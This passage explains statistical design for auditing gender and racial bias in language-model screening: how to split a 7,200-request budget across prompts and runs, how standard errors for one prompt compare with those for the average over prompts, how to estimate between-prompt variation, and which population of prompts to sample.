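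The aid appeals may also be the cause. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's material on their five models, both effects were in the same direction as in his study, at +0.193 points for Black claimants' ratings and −0.064 positions for Asian claimants' ranks. Neither was significant, so the material is worth investigating but has not yet been shown to be the cause.

### Spending 7,200 requests

Suppose an auditor can send 7,200 requests and wants to know whether a model accepts men more often than women. She has 12 base profiles in two versions each, as in the Italian study. She could run one prompt 300 times on each of the 24 versions, or run 100 prompts three times each on every version. The first design estimates the gap between men and women under that one prompt, while the second estimates the average gap across the 100 prompts.

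With K prompts and N requests in total, half of them for each gender:

variance of the average gap = variance of the gap between prompts / K + 4 × within-profile variance / N

Only the first term depends on the number of prompts. The table assumes that the true gap has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across prompts and that the within-profile variance is 0.10, as in the earlier example of a yes-or-no outcome. It treats the 12 profiles as fixed.

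| Prompts | Runs of each version per prompt | Standard error for one prompt's gap (points) | Standard error for the average over all possible prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

Testing a single prompt gives a very precise estimate for that prompt, but the auditor may report its uncertainty of 0.7 as if it applied to prompts in general, where the uncertainty is more than four times as large. Increasing the number of prompts from one to 30 removes most of that uncertainty, and increasing it to 100 adds little. For a general claim, 30 prompts with ten runs each is a sensible choice. Ten prompts are better if the auditor also wants to draw conclusions about each one.

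To find out why results differ, she should vary the three choices independently. She could use 15 wordings of a rating question and 15 of a yes-or-no question, combine each with two roles, and run every combination five times on each of the 24 versions, which also comes to 7,200 requests. Within the yes-or-no half, this design could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between one role's gap and the other's. Rankings need a separate budget because each request contains several candidates.

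The report should give the average gap and how much the gap varies between prompts. With 30 prompts, the observed gaps would have a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, but most of that is noise within each prompt. Subtracting the noise variance recovers the true figure:

√(5.1² − 4.1²) ≈ 3 points

If the average gap is 2 points in favour of men, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8, but the gap under a new prompt could be between roughly −4 and 8. The auditor could say that the model favours men on average across such prompts, but she could not tell an employer whether it favours men or women under his own prompt.

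Hida and colleagues argue that audits should look for the worst case, which is reasonable when a single bad prompt could harm many applicants. But the largest of 30 noisy estimates will look alarming even if all the prompts are equally biased. If the true gap were 2 points for every prompt, the worst prompt would typically show a gap of about 10. An auditor should run that prompt again and report only the new result.

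### Which prompts to sample

The auditor has to specify which population of prompts the average in the table refers to. An employer's screening software may use one fixed prompt for every applicant. For a claim about that product, that prompt is the whole population, so the auditor should use it for all 7,200 requests, in the format the product uses, rather than split them across thirty paraphrases that the product doesn't use.

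When people type their own requests into ChatGPT, their prompts vary in wording, role and format, and some are far more common than others. Paraphrases from a language model, like those of An and colleagues, are a convenient substitute for these prompts but may all be in the same tidy style. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (2025) found that rewriting bias tests in an informal style changed the scores of older models, in one case lowering the measured bias by 8 per cent. An auditor could instead ask 30 recruiters to write the prompt they would use, and weight each prompt by how often people ask that kind of question.

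An auditor who can test only one prompt can still make a sound claim by stating that it covers only that prompt. In their study of pain treatment, for example, Young and Matthews limit their null result to a "single-prompt, JSON-constrained task", in which the model had to answer in a fixed data format.
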